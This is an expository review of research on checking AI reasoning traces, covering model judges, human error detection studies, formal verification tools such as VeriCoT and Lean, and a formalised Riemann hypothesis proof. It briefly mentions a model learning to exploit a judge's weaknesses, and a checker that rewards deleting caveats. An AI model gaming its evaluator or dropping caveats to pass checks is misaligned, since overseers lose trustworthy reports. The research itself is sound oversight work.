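Judges may also fill in a missing premise. A logic puzzle in *LogicGraph* (2026) includes a numbered rule that any operational dispenser is controlled. One trace reached the conclusion "controlled" without citing this rule. A formal checker rejected the step, but the model judges accepted it. Whether accepting it was a mistake depends on the standard. A person who could see the puzzle might also supply the rule, but a judge that does this automatically can't tell whether the writer knew it.

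*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) tested whether judges notice omissions by deleting a required step from solutions to school arithmetic problems. Four open models judged 150 solutions each and passed between 78% and 99% of the damaged ones. The largest, with 26 billion parameters, flagged 4.7% of the solutions with a deleted step, 29.3% of those with an invented fact and 2.0% of the intact ones. A judge can notice a missing step only by working out what should have been there, whereas an invented fact is on the page.

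These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because Madiraju asked whether the answer followed, not whether every step was present. A judge can reasonably accept a solution if the missing line is easy to infer, as when a trace leaves out a multiplication but gives both numbers and the product. Emmons and colleagues explicitly told their judge to look for missing reasoning, and it lowered its coverage scores when they removed the most important step. Their judge was also a much stronger model, so the wording of the question may explain only part of the difference.

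Fluent writing seems to make errors harder for judges to spot. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared model and expert grades on a scale from 0 to 7. Without a reference solution, the judge gave weak proofs 1.7 points too many on average. In 16 of the 20 largest disagreements, the proof was polished but contained a fundamental error. However, the study did not compare grades for the same argument in polished and clumsy wording, so the errors in sophisticated proofs may simply be harder to find.

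The same study found that its grader was sometimes too strict. After a minor slip, such as a mislabelled point in a diagram, it sometimes treated every later claim as unproven and gave far fewer points than a human would. Stricter instructions may therefore make a judge miss fewer errors but wrongly flag more correct steps.

The evidence that judges favour their own output is mixed. In Pandit and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other two models'. This could reflect favouritism, but GPT-5's detection rate was also lowest on Gemini's errors, so they may just have been harder to catch. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps from every model.

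*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that if a judge supplies the reward in training, using the same family of judges for the final evaluation is circular. A model that has learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses would then score very well. A similar problem can arise when a judge is tested on labels it helped create. For one task in CatchBench, a fault counted as real only if two particular models had both reported it. Either of those models would automatically have had a detection rate of 100%, so Zhao and colleagues used a third model as the judge.

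### Which steps changed the outcome

A judge may also have to say which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether this is possible from the text alone. They cut a trace after each step and had the model that wrote it continue from there 50 times. Let *V*ₜ be the share of continuations that end in the model's original answer when restarted after step *t*. The importance of the step, which the study calls its advantage, is

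*A*ₜ = *V*ₜ − *V*ₜ₋₁.

Two steps in one geometry trace look almost the same because both raise the possibility of a mistake. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer. The second led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Fifty samples are barely enough to measure this, because when the true chance is one half, each estimate is typically off by 7 points and the difference between two estimates by 10. The researchers therefore looked for shifts that lasted over several steps, and required 95% confidence that a shift exceeded the threshold. In traces from Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only about 2% of steps qualified.

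Even a perfect judge could not match labels that contain sampling noise. To estimate the best attainable score, Du and colleagues used half of the samples to predict labels based on the other half. The best untrained judge, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored about nine times below this ceiling on held-out problems. Judges trained for the task did better, but mainly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that these trained judges ranked highest, this many were consequential:

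| Final answer of the trace | Trained judges | Attainable ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | About 61% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

Judges may have succeeded on wrong answers partly because the consequential step in those traces was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot. For right answers, trained judges with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. This suggests that the text contains little information about which steps turned the model towards its answer, although much stronger judges might find more.

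These results are evidence against using a trace to tell what drove the model. They don't show that judges are bad at checking validity, because a step's importance can be unrelated to its validity. If a model always solves the pens problem, restarting it at any point gives $36 every time, so every step of the four-pack trace has zero importance. A customer who wants to verify the price still needs those steps. A false statement that the model soon corrects may also have no importance.

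### Does a high legibility score mean that errors will be found?

No study described here tests this directly. Emmons and colleagues rated only traces with right answers and did not measure whether anyone could find errors in them. Their example of an invented law of triangles shows that a trace can contain an obvious falsehood and still get full marks. A subtle error in equally clear prose would get the same marks, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a reader can find the errors.

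Comparisons between studies give some reason to doubt that highly rated traces make errors easy to find. GPT-OSS-120B scored 99.7% for legibility, but in Roytburg and colleagues' experiment, the small model Phi-3-Mini caught only 35% of the natural errors in GPT-OSS-120B's mathematics traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest coverage score of the five models, but Pandit and colleagues found that its errors were the hardest for judges to catch. However, Pandit and colleagues tested written solutions to olympiad problems, while Emmons and colleagues rated internal traces. Strong models may also make subtler mistakes, however well they write.

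A proper test would take faulty traces of similar difficulty, rate their legibility and compare how often errors are found at each level. It would need a wider range of traces than leading models usually produce, because scores between 94% and 100% vary little. A very low score is easier to interpret when the readers are human, because people can't find an error in a text they can't read. Among readable traces, more evidence supports transfer utility as a predictor, at least for Phi-3-Mini in mathematics.

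## How well do people find errors in a trace?

In experiments, people noticed most of the errors that researchers planted in short worked solutions. But they often picked the wrong step as the faulty one, and they overlooked most missing steps. The readers were mainly students and online workers, and the texts were rarely longer than a paragraph. Researchers have hardly measured how well anyone checks the long raw traces that reasoning models write.

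### Naming the faulty step

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested whether the format of a solution affects how well people check it. OpenAI's GPT-5 solved the same problems in six formats. In the plain format, the prompt told the model to think step by step. In plan-and-solve, the model wrote a plan and then carried it out. In least-to-most, it divided the problem into smaller questions and answered them in order. For the pens problem, these would be "How many packs does the customer need?" and "What do they cost?" The other formats were a direct answer, several separate solutions with a vote on the answer, and a solution based on a general template for that type of problem.

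The problems covered school arithmetic, logic, and questions that require combining facts from several passages. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats. The solutions averaged 3.8 steps and came from the model's visible response, since OpenAI withholds the raw trace. The researchers then planted one error in some of the solutions, either a wrong calculation or a false premise.

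Fifty students, recruited in class, each checked one problem in all six formats. Some versions contained errors. For each version, students chose the step they thought was wrong, "No error" or "I cannot determine". The table gives the results. Its fourth column is calculated from the published counts.

| Format | Errors noticed | Right step, among those who named a step | Right step, among all faulty solutions | False alarms on sound solutions |
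|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 88% | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |
| Least-to-most | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 73% | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| Several solutions and a vote | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 65% | 13 of 104 (12.5%) |
| Direct answer | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 58% | 3 of 24 (12.5%) |
| Plan-and-solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 50% | 5 of 26 (19.2%) |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 44% | 4 of 23 (17.4%) |

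Participants noticed errors about equally often in every format, between 92% and 96% of the time, though these rates are slightly inflated because Lim and colleagues counted "I cannot determine" as noticing. The formats differed in how often participants could locate the error. They named the right step in 21 of 24 cases with plain solutions, but in only 12 of 24 with plan-and-solve. If the format had no effect, a gap this large would arise in only about one experiment in a hundred. Plan-and-solve may be harder because readers see each move twice, once in the plan and once when the model carries it out, and can't tell which is wrong.

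The evidence on false alarms is much weaker. The rate was 19.2% for plan-and-solve and 7.7% for the plain format, but the difference is three answers out of 26. A gap at least this large would arise by chance about 40% of the time.

Participants who found the right step often didn't know what was wrong with it. They also had to choose the type of error from a list, and across all formats they chose correctly in 43 of 109 cases. A reader who finds the bad line but misunderstands the error may not be able to fix it. In the three-pack trace, for example, a reader might suspect the line "3.33, which rounds to 3" and correct the division instead of the rounding.

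The high rates of noticing probably overstate how well people check a single solution. Each participant saw the same problem six times, so a number that differed from the one in the other versions would stand out even to someone who hadn't followed the argument. A user normally sees only one version. The comparison between formats is also uneven, because the questions about combining facts contained planted errors in only two of the six formats, least-to-most and the template.

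### Missing steps

*Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 800 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw a picture and a short description of a social situation, followed by a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Each saw only one trace and had nothing to compare it with. The researchers first asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error.

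Park and colleagues started with traces that two annotators had checked for faults. They left some unchanged and damaged the others in one of three ways. For an omission, they deleted a sentence that the verdict depended on and hid the gap. For a contradiction, they reversed a claim so that it conflicted with the rest of the trace. For an invented detail, they added something that appeared in neither the picture nor the description.

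Participants flagged 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invented detail, but only 39.4% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean traces, so deleting a necessary sentence raised the flagging rate by only 24 percentage points, compared with more than 50 points for each of the other two faults.

People find a missing step harder to notice than an invented fact, because nothing on the page points to it. In Ought's experiment with film reviews, most of what the human judges overlooked was missing evidence. The largest model judge in Madiraju's experiment also found missing steps harder to notice than invented facts.

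Park and colleagues suggest that some participants who accepted an incomplete trace may have thought the missing premise was too obvious to mention. If the four-pack trace left out the sentence about the shop not splitting packs, a customer who had read the question could supply it. Accepting the trace would be a mistake only if the customer had never considered whether the premise was true. The experiment can't distinguish readers who filled the gap from those who didn't see it, so 39.4% may understate how well people handle omissions.

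The wording of the question may also matter. When Park and colleagues put the same general question to a model judge, it flagged 31% of the omissions and 20% of the clean traces. When the instructions defined the three types of fault, it flagged 79% of the omissions and still only 20% of the clean traces. When instructed to look specifically for missing premises, it flagged 90% of the omissions but also 50% of the clean traces. The researchers did not try these instructions on people. A human checker with a list of possible faults might also catch more omissions, perhaps with the same rise in false alarms.

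This weakness matters more if models often leave out necessary steps. Park and colleagues collected explanations from six models and found that omissions were the most common fault. However, they used GPT-5.2 to label the faults, with the same definitions that produced false alarms on 20% of clean traces. In a repeat of the analysis, the judge flagged at least one fault in 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations, barely more than the 20% expected if all of them were clean.

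### Agreement with the answer

Half of Park and colleagues' traces ended in the same verdict the scenario's original annotators gave, and half ended in the opposite verdict. The table shows how often participants reported an error in each group.

| Trace | Flagged when the verdict was right | Flagged when the verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
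| Invented detail | 51% | 78% |

A wrong verdict made participants more suspicious of every type of trace, including clean ones, but hardly improved their ability to tell faulty reasoning from sound. They flagged contradictions 51 points more often than clean traces when the verdict was right, and 55 points more often when it was wrong. For omissions, the difference fell from 27 points to 21.

A flag is less reliable when the trace's verdict is wrong. Suppose half the traces in a set are clean and half have an omission. By the rates in the table, 89% of the flags would be correct if the verdicts were right, but only 64% if they were wrong. Many participants seem to have rejected the verdict and then reported an error in the trace. Almost everyone has an opinion about whether a person in a picture is behaving badly, but someone checking a difficult proof may have no opinion about its result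 and would have to find any error from the steps alone.

Participants also rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system, each from 1 to 7. The two ratings were strongly correlated (0.82, where the maximum is 1). On faulty traces, participants who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for clean traces, while those who flagged an error gave an average of 1.99.

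Park and colleagues present this as evidence that people base their trust on the outcome and do not check the reasoning. The averages do show that people who miss an error rate the system much as if the reasoning were sound. But they don't suggest blind trust, because even clean traces scored below the middle of the scale. They also don't show that noticing an error lowers trust, because a participant who disliked the verdict might have reported an error, disagreed and given a low trust rating, all for that reason.

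The researchers also varied the tone of the traces, adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some, and "definitely" and "it is evident that" to others. Participants flagged 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Tone made little difference to agreement or trust. According to Park and colleagues, confident wording makes readers less likely to notice errors, especially omissions.

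The overall figures overstate how much confident wording kept people from finding errors. They appear to include clean traces, since participants flagged about 58% of the faulty traces on average, more than the rate for any of the three tones. Some of the fall from 50.4% to 40.5% may therefore come from fewer false alarms. Confident wording made people less likely to object, but this alone doesn't mean they became worse at telling good reasoning from bad.

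### Highlighted facts

Another way to help readers is to show them where each fact in a solution comes from. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) had models repeat the question, mark its key facts and mark where the solution used them. The reader sees each fact and its later uses in the same colour. In the pens problem, "packs of 12" in the question and "÷ 12" in the solution might both be yellow.

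The researchers tested the highlights on 63 students, each of whom judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions. One group saw the highlights, and the other saw the same text without them, so the wording could not explain any difference. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Participants had two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper. They judged whether the final answer was right, not whether each step was valid.

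Highlights reduced the average time per answer from 62 seconds to 47. Participants with highlights accepted 84.5% of the right answers, compared with 78.8% without. But they rejected only 54.8% of the wrong answers, slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 72.2% without highlights.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still help overall, because models are right most of the time. If a model answers a share *m* of questions correctly, and people judge right answers correctly at rate *h*₁ and wrong answers at rate *h*₀, their overall accuracy is

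*P* = *m* × *h*₁ + (1 − *m*) × *h*₀.

At the measured rates, highlights raise *P* when *m* is above about 75%. The table applies the formula to 1,000 answers from a model that is right 95% of the time.

| Outcome | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 830 | 785 |
| Right answers rejected | 147 | 201 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 23 | 14 |

With highlights, people make 45 more correct judgements but also accept nine more wrong answers. Accepting every answer unread would give 950 correct judgements, more than either group made, so higher overall accuracy doesn't mean better checking. The share of accepted answers that are wrong, which Palod and colleagues call false trust, rises from 1.8% to 2.7% in this example.

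The benefit is also less certain than the harm. Results varied widely between participants. If the groups were about equal in size, the 5.7-point gain on right answers is smaller than its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. The 17.4-point loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error.

Part of that loss may come from the scoring. When a participant ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect", because they thought an answer that couldn't be verified in two minutes deserved little confidence. Readers without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. This would raise both their detection rate and their false alarm rate, and both were higher.

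Still, some of the wrong answers that participants accepted show how highlights can mislead. In one, a football kicker scored field goals of 46, 19 and 37 yards in the last quarter. The model didn't highlight the third and counted only two. In another, a festival cost ¥420, a youth club would pay a fifth of that and the organiser had ¥90. The model correctly calculated the club's share as ¥84 but subtracted only the ¥90, so it said that ¥330 was missing instead of ¥246. The facts were highlighted correctly, but matching colours couldn't draw attention to the solution's failure to subtract the ¥84.

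### Long traces and expert readers

Reasoning models' own traces are much longer than any of these texts and often change direction. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nine people who regularly used such models. Each read a trace containing errors and tried to find them and explain their causes.

Respondents complained that traces were too long, repetitive and lacked a summary. Four of the nine had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises when the model corrected itself or returned to an earlier point. To check a trace, one respondent first asked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another looked for key assumptions and results, and a third looked for errors where the model repeated itself. Some searched the web to check facts. A reader who checks only parts of a trace can miss an error elsewhere.

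Chen and colleagues built a tool called ReasonDiag to help such readers. It splits a trace into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one depends on. It checks factual claims against web searches. To check inferences, it has a language model translate them into formal logic, which a conventional program then tests. A diagram marks the suspect steps in red and connects them to the later steps that rely on them.

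The researchers tested the automatic part on 13 traces in which postgraduate annotators had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences. Averaged over the traces, the tool found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The tool could misjudge one early step and then flag many of the steps that depended on it, so false alarms tended to multiply. In one trace with 154 checkable sentences, the tool caught every error, but only about one in twenty of its flags was right.

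People therefore have to check the tool's work as well as the model's. Chen and colleagues accept this, reasoning that a missed error forces the user to search the whole trace, while a false alarm adds only one step to check. This is reasonable if users examine each flag carefully, but a user who learns that most flags are wrong may begin to ignore them.

Sixteen people then used the tool on two traces, one about arithmetic and one about baseball, and explained their thinking as they worked. A mathematics student started from the wrong answer at the end of a 97-step trace and followed the red lines back to the source of the error. The model had written that it needed to borrow one from the thousands column but did not reduce that digit. A doctoral student in machine learning examined the baseball trace and noticed that the model gave a player's statistics with phrases such as "I'm not sure",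 then used them as established facts.

Chen and colleagues didn't test their conclusion that the tool helps people find errors better than plain text does. Every participant had the tool, and the researchers measured opinions rather than the number of errors found. Participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating faulty steps. One said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another couldn't follow the connecting lines where there were many. Both traces contained errors, so the interviews also don't show how often users would reject a sound trace.

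Studies of experts are equally scarce. The closest evidence comes from experts who labelled data for tests of model judges. Those who marked olympiad solutions for Pandit and colleagues spent about two and a half hours on each, while Kirchner and colleagues' contractors had 45 seconds. The postgraduates who labelled Chen and colleagues' 13 traces settled their disagreements by discussion, so their labels don't show how many errors each would have caught alone. None of these studies gives a detection rate for a single expert reading a long raw trace.

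Results from short solutions can't fill this gap. Lim and colleagues' lowest false alarm rate was 7.7% on solutions of about four steps, or roughly 2% per step. At that rate, a reader whose errors were independent would reject nearly every sound 200-step trace. A real reader would more likely get tired and start skimming, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. Nobody can calculate the balance between false alarms and missed errors from experiments with four-step solutions.

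### What readers prefer

Lim and colleagues asked participants which of six explanation formats they found most helpful, after they had checked all six. Thirteen chose plan-and-solve, eleven chose plain solutions and eleven chose least-to-most. Plan-and-solve was the most popular format but ranked fifth for locating errors. Developers may be tempted to ask people the same question instead of measuring detection, which requires planted errors and many readers.

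Lim and colleagues emphasise this mismatch, but plan-and-solve led plain solutions by only two votes among 50 people, which is weak evidence that people prefer it. On more specific questions, participants judged the formats fairly well. Sixteen, the largest group, said that plain solutions made incorrect steps easiest to detect. Thirteen said that least-to-most made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, and that format came second in the test.

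Participants' confidence did not match their accuracy. When asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 chose plan-and-solve, with which they located only half of the errors. Only four chose plain solutions, with which they located 88%. A plan may reassure readers by showing that the model has a method, even if it doesn't help them find a mistake in the calculation.

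Participants' ratings of how easy each format was to understand were also an unreliable guide to how well they found errors. On a scale from 1 to 5, plain solutions were rated highest (4.12), in line with participants' performance on them. But least-to-most was rated only 3.28, below plan-and-solve (3.62) and the direct answer (3.66), although participants located errors more often with least-to-most than with either. Dividing a problem into small questions may make a solution tedious to read but make each part easier to check.

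Explanations may also affect whether people check at all. Lim and colleagues asked participants whether they would verify the reasoning before using it for a real decision, on a scale from 1 ("definitely") to 5 (would not). The average was 1.84 for the direct answer, 2.44 for plain solutions and 2.64 for plan-and-solve. Participants were least inclined to check plan-and-solve, the format that gave them the most confidence. These are stated intentions, and the participants had nothing at stake.

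ReasonDiag's users rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors, but ratings can't replace a count of the errors people find and the sound steps they wrongly reject. To find out whether the tool works, researchers would have to give it to some readers and the plain trace to others, include traces without errors, and compare the two groups on both counts.

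## Can a computer check the steps instead?

A conventional program can check thousands of steps equally thoroughly, but only after a model or a person has translated the prose into a format it can process. Researchers have tried formats ranging from numbered sentences to complete formal proofs. Stricter formats make the check more reliable, but they make the result depend more on the translation.

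### Numbered premises

An early attempt, *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023), kept the reasoning in prose and changed only its layout. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 was almost useless at judging whole traces. Half the traces were faulty, and the model's accuracy was close to 50% on five of six question sets because it accepted nearly every trace.

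Their format, Natural Program, makes the model list the facts in the question and number them. Each reasoning step then gets its own number and names the earlier lines it uses. A checker, which is still a language model, receives one step at a time with only the lines that the step names. One trace from the study goes roughly like this:

- #1: March had 0.81 inches of rain.
- #2: April had 0.35 inches less than March.
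- #3: How much rain did April have?
- #4 (by #2): 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 inches.

The answer is right, but step #4 cites only #2, and the 0.81 comes from #1. A checker given only #2 and #4 has no source for that number, so it rejects the step, though a person reading the whole problem would probably accept it. Ling and colleagues count the missing reference as an error, and they found that filtering out such traces slightly lowered the accuracy of the final answers.

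The table shows how the checker's performance changed with what it saw, averaged over the six question sets.

| What the checker saw | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace | 7% | 3% |
| One step and every earlier line | 48% | 34% |
| One step and only the lines it names | 54% | 15% |

Removing irrelevant lines more than halved the false alarms. Leaving the worked example out of the prompt lowered the third method's overall accuracy from 69% to 53%. Current judges are far better at assessing whole traces than GPT-3.5 was, so the size of the improvement is out of date.

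The format would help with the sales-tax trace, because no numbered fact mentions a tax. But Natural Program also allows steps to use common knowledge, such as the number of days in November, so the checker would still have to decide whether a 20% sales tax counts as common knowledge.

The checker also can't correct a misreading of the question. In one problem, Melanie has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and her parents give her another 46 pennies. The question is how many pennies she has. GPT-3.5 converted the quarters into 250 pennies and started from 267, but the intended answer is 63. The later steps followed from that reading, and the checker did not detect the mistake.

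### Steps as logical formulas

A stricter method replaces the model's judgment of each step with a calculation. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate each step into a logical formula. Z3, a conventional solver program, then tests whether the formula follows from what the trace has already established. It searches for a situation in which all the established formulas are true and the new one is false. If none exists, the step follows.

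Their main example asks whether Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with his father, qualifies for a benefit in 2023. One step says that he is at most 18 that year, which becomes

age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.

This doesn't follow from his year of birth alone, because the solver has no information about how ages work. The language model therefore proposes a premise from common sense: for every person *x* and year *y*,

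age(*x*, *y*) ≤ *y* − birth year(*x*).

The step now follows, since 2023 − 2005 = 18. The model takes another premise from the document, that children under 21 who live with a parent qualify, and the solver confirms the conclusion. The user gets a list of everything they must accept to accept the argument.

If a step fails, the system gives one of three reasons: the step contradicts what came before, it lacks support even after the model has looked for premises, or the model can't translate it. Missing support was the most common reason. In one logic puzzle, a trace included the claim that nothing eats anything except that the mouse eats the tiger. This is false because the puzzle states that the rabbit eats the dog. The model had not translated that sentence for the solver, so the system reported the claim only as unsupported.

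A trace passes only if every step passes. The table shows how often traces passed and how often the final answers were right. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Questions | Traces that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (logic puzzles) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% |
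| SARA (US tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% |

In the logic puzzles, passing was strong evidence that the answer was right. Only about 86 traces passed in biomedicine and about 56 in tax law, and the differences in accuracy there are small enough that they could be due to chance. In all three subjects, most traces failed, including many with right answers, though some of those may have deserved to fail, as the sales-tax trace would. The figures are based on whether answers were right, so we can't use them to calculate how often the check catches wrong steps or flags correct ones.

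### Traces as small programs

In *VeryTrace*, a program checks the parts of a trace that it can calculate, and a model judges the rest. A language model translates the trace into a small formal language with four kinds of step: assuming something from the problem, computing a value, deducing a claim and stating the conclusion.

Before that, in a separate call, the model receives only the problem and writes down the problem's facts and constraints. If it also received the trace, it might leave out a constraint that the trace violates, making the trace look valid.

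For the pens problem, the first stage might record a pack size of 12, an order of 40 and the constraint

packs × 12 ≥ 40.

The second stage would translate the three-pack trace into two computations, packs = 3 and cost = 3 × 9 = 27. A program that checked only the arithmetic would accept both. The constraint would expose the error because 3 × 12 is 36. If the first stage missed the constraint, the program would have nothing to compare 36 with.

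The program also confirms that each step refers only to earlier ones. Model judges check the deductions and any constraints that remain in prose. If the trace fails, the original model receives a description of the fault and tries again, up to five times. The table gives the results for Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking. The last column shows the share of computation checks that the program could do without a model judge.

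| Task | Model alone | With Natural Program | With VeryTrace | Computation checks by program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 AIME mathematics | 83.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 80.7% |
| Planning a robot's route | 60.3% | 68.3% | 89.3% | 62–71% |
| Family relationships in stories | 36.0% | 58.3% | 70.0% | 2.8% |

The gain in mathematics was two problems out of 30. In the stories, where the program could check almost nothing, VeryTrace did no better than a simpler method in which the model writes questions to check its own draft (70.3%).

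The program's checks account for only part of the gains. When the researchers had a model judge do those checks as well, average success in planning fell from 90% to 87%, still far above the 60% for the model alone. Most of the improvement in planning seems to come from the structured format and the chance to revise. In mathematics, accuracy fell back to 83.3%, though the difference is again two problems.

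### The translation problem

A solver or proof checker tests the formal version of an argument, so someone still has to confirm that this version means the same as the original. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their system can prove that the translated steps follow from the premises, but not that the translation or the premises are correct.

*FaithformBench* (2026) tests for two kinds of mistranslation. In "error induction", a correct step becomes a false formula, so the check raises a false alarm. The four-pack trace gives 40 ÷ 12 as about 3.33, and a translator that drops "about" produces the false equation 40/12 = 3.33. In "silent correction", a wrong step becomes a true formula, so the check misses the error. The three-pack trace ends with the wrong conclusion that three packs are enough. If a translator writes this in Lean as 40 / 12 = 3, using whole numbers, Lean will accept it,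 because its whole-number division discards the remainder.

A mistranslation can look right even to someone who reads it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The Lean version covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

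In that case the mistake would become apparent, because nobody could prove the false statement. A translation that weakens the original claim is more dangerous, because someone may prove it without noticing the mistake.

Such errors can be common even in university mathematics, where terms have exact definitions. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 statements. One system produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but the study's judge accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful to the original. Human reviewers confirmed that 23.8 points of this 29.5-point gap were real errors, so more than a quarter of the well-formed translations were wrong. The problem was much less severe for another system, which had a gap of only 1.3 points.

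Translating back and forth can catch some errors. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes a method that turns a statement into logic, the logic back into prose, and the prose into logic again. If the two formal versions differ, at least one translation has changed the meaning. But agreement doesn't prove that the first translation was right. If the first translation turns "positive whole numbers" into natural numbers including zero, the later ones can preserve that mistake, and the two formal versions will still match.

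### Unstated premises

Everyday reasoning is harder to translate because people leave out most of what they rely on. When Feng and colleagues stopped the language model from adding premises, the share of traces that passed fell to 3.3% for logic puzzles, 2.9% for biomedicine and 0.6% for tax law. The missing facts can be as basic as "a father is a parent".

The example about Charlie shows how easy it is to overlook an unstated premise. Feng and colleagues write that if the step had been "Charlie is at most 15", the premise about ages would have contradicted it. Under their own formulas it would not, because that premise only limits Charlie's age to at most 18, which is compatible with his being 15 or younger. The solver would find the step unsupported, but to find a contradiction it would need a further premise that a person's age is at least the current year minus the year of birth, minus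 one. Anyone who knows how birthdays work assumes this automatically, as Feng and colleagues apparently did.

Adding the missing premises brings back the need for judgement, because a false premise can make a bad step follow logically. Feng and colleagues therefore had a model judge the added premises. It found 83.9% of the common-sense premises in the tax questions acceptable, so about one in six was doubtful by the model's standard, even if the solver's calculation was perfect.

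Some sentences can't be expressed in the formal language. One tax trace contained the statement that "there might be jurisdictional implications", which the model couldn't translate because it expresses a possibility. When the system reported the failure, the model deleted the sentence and the new trace passed. The answer didn't depend on the deleted sentence, but a procedure that rewards such deletions could also remove caveats that a reader needs.

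### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Mathematics is better suited to formal checking because its definitions are already precise, and many have been written in code. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathlib, the main library for Lean, contains over 100,000 definitions and nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use.

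Translating a proof into a form a computer can check used to take people years. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The most extreme case so far is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The conjecture is that every point where the Riemann zeta function equals zero has real part ½, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. It consisted of 175,187 files containing about 17 million lines of Lean.

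No person could realistically read the whole Lean proof, which would take eight years at five seconds a line, eight hours a day, with no days off. A conventional paper would not have solved the problem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. That is far longer than the four-colour proof, which Tymoczko already considered unsurveyable. Yet one independent checker, nanoda, accepted the full proof in about 28 minutes, as Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* on the day the proof was released.

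The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein checked both versions, and his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that six checking programs accepted the shorter one after a five-hour run.

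Neither version is a record of how Claude and Alpöge found the argument, but a valid proof doesn't need to be.

### Checking the theorem

Before trusting the checkers, a person has to know what they have checked. For the Riemann hypothesis, that means reading two files. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the original proof, shows that these files contain everything the proof claims and the other 175,185 supply the argument.

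The formal statement of the hypothesis also came from a separate project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025), which added it to Mathlib. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and it existed before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to make the proof easier. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's files prove exactly this statement.

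This check is sometimes harder. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of finite symmetry. According to the Xena post, understanding the theorem's statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the list.

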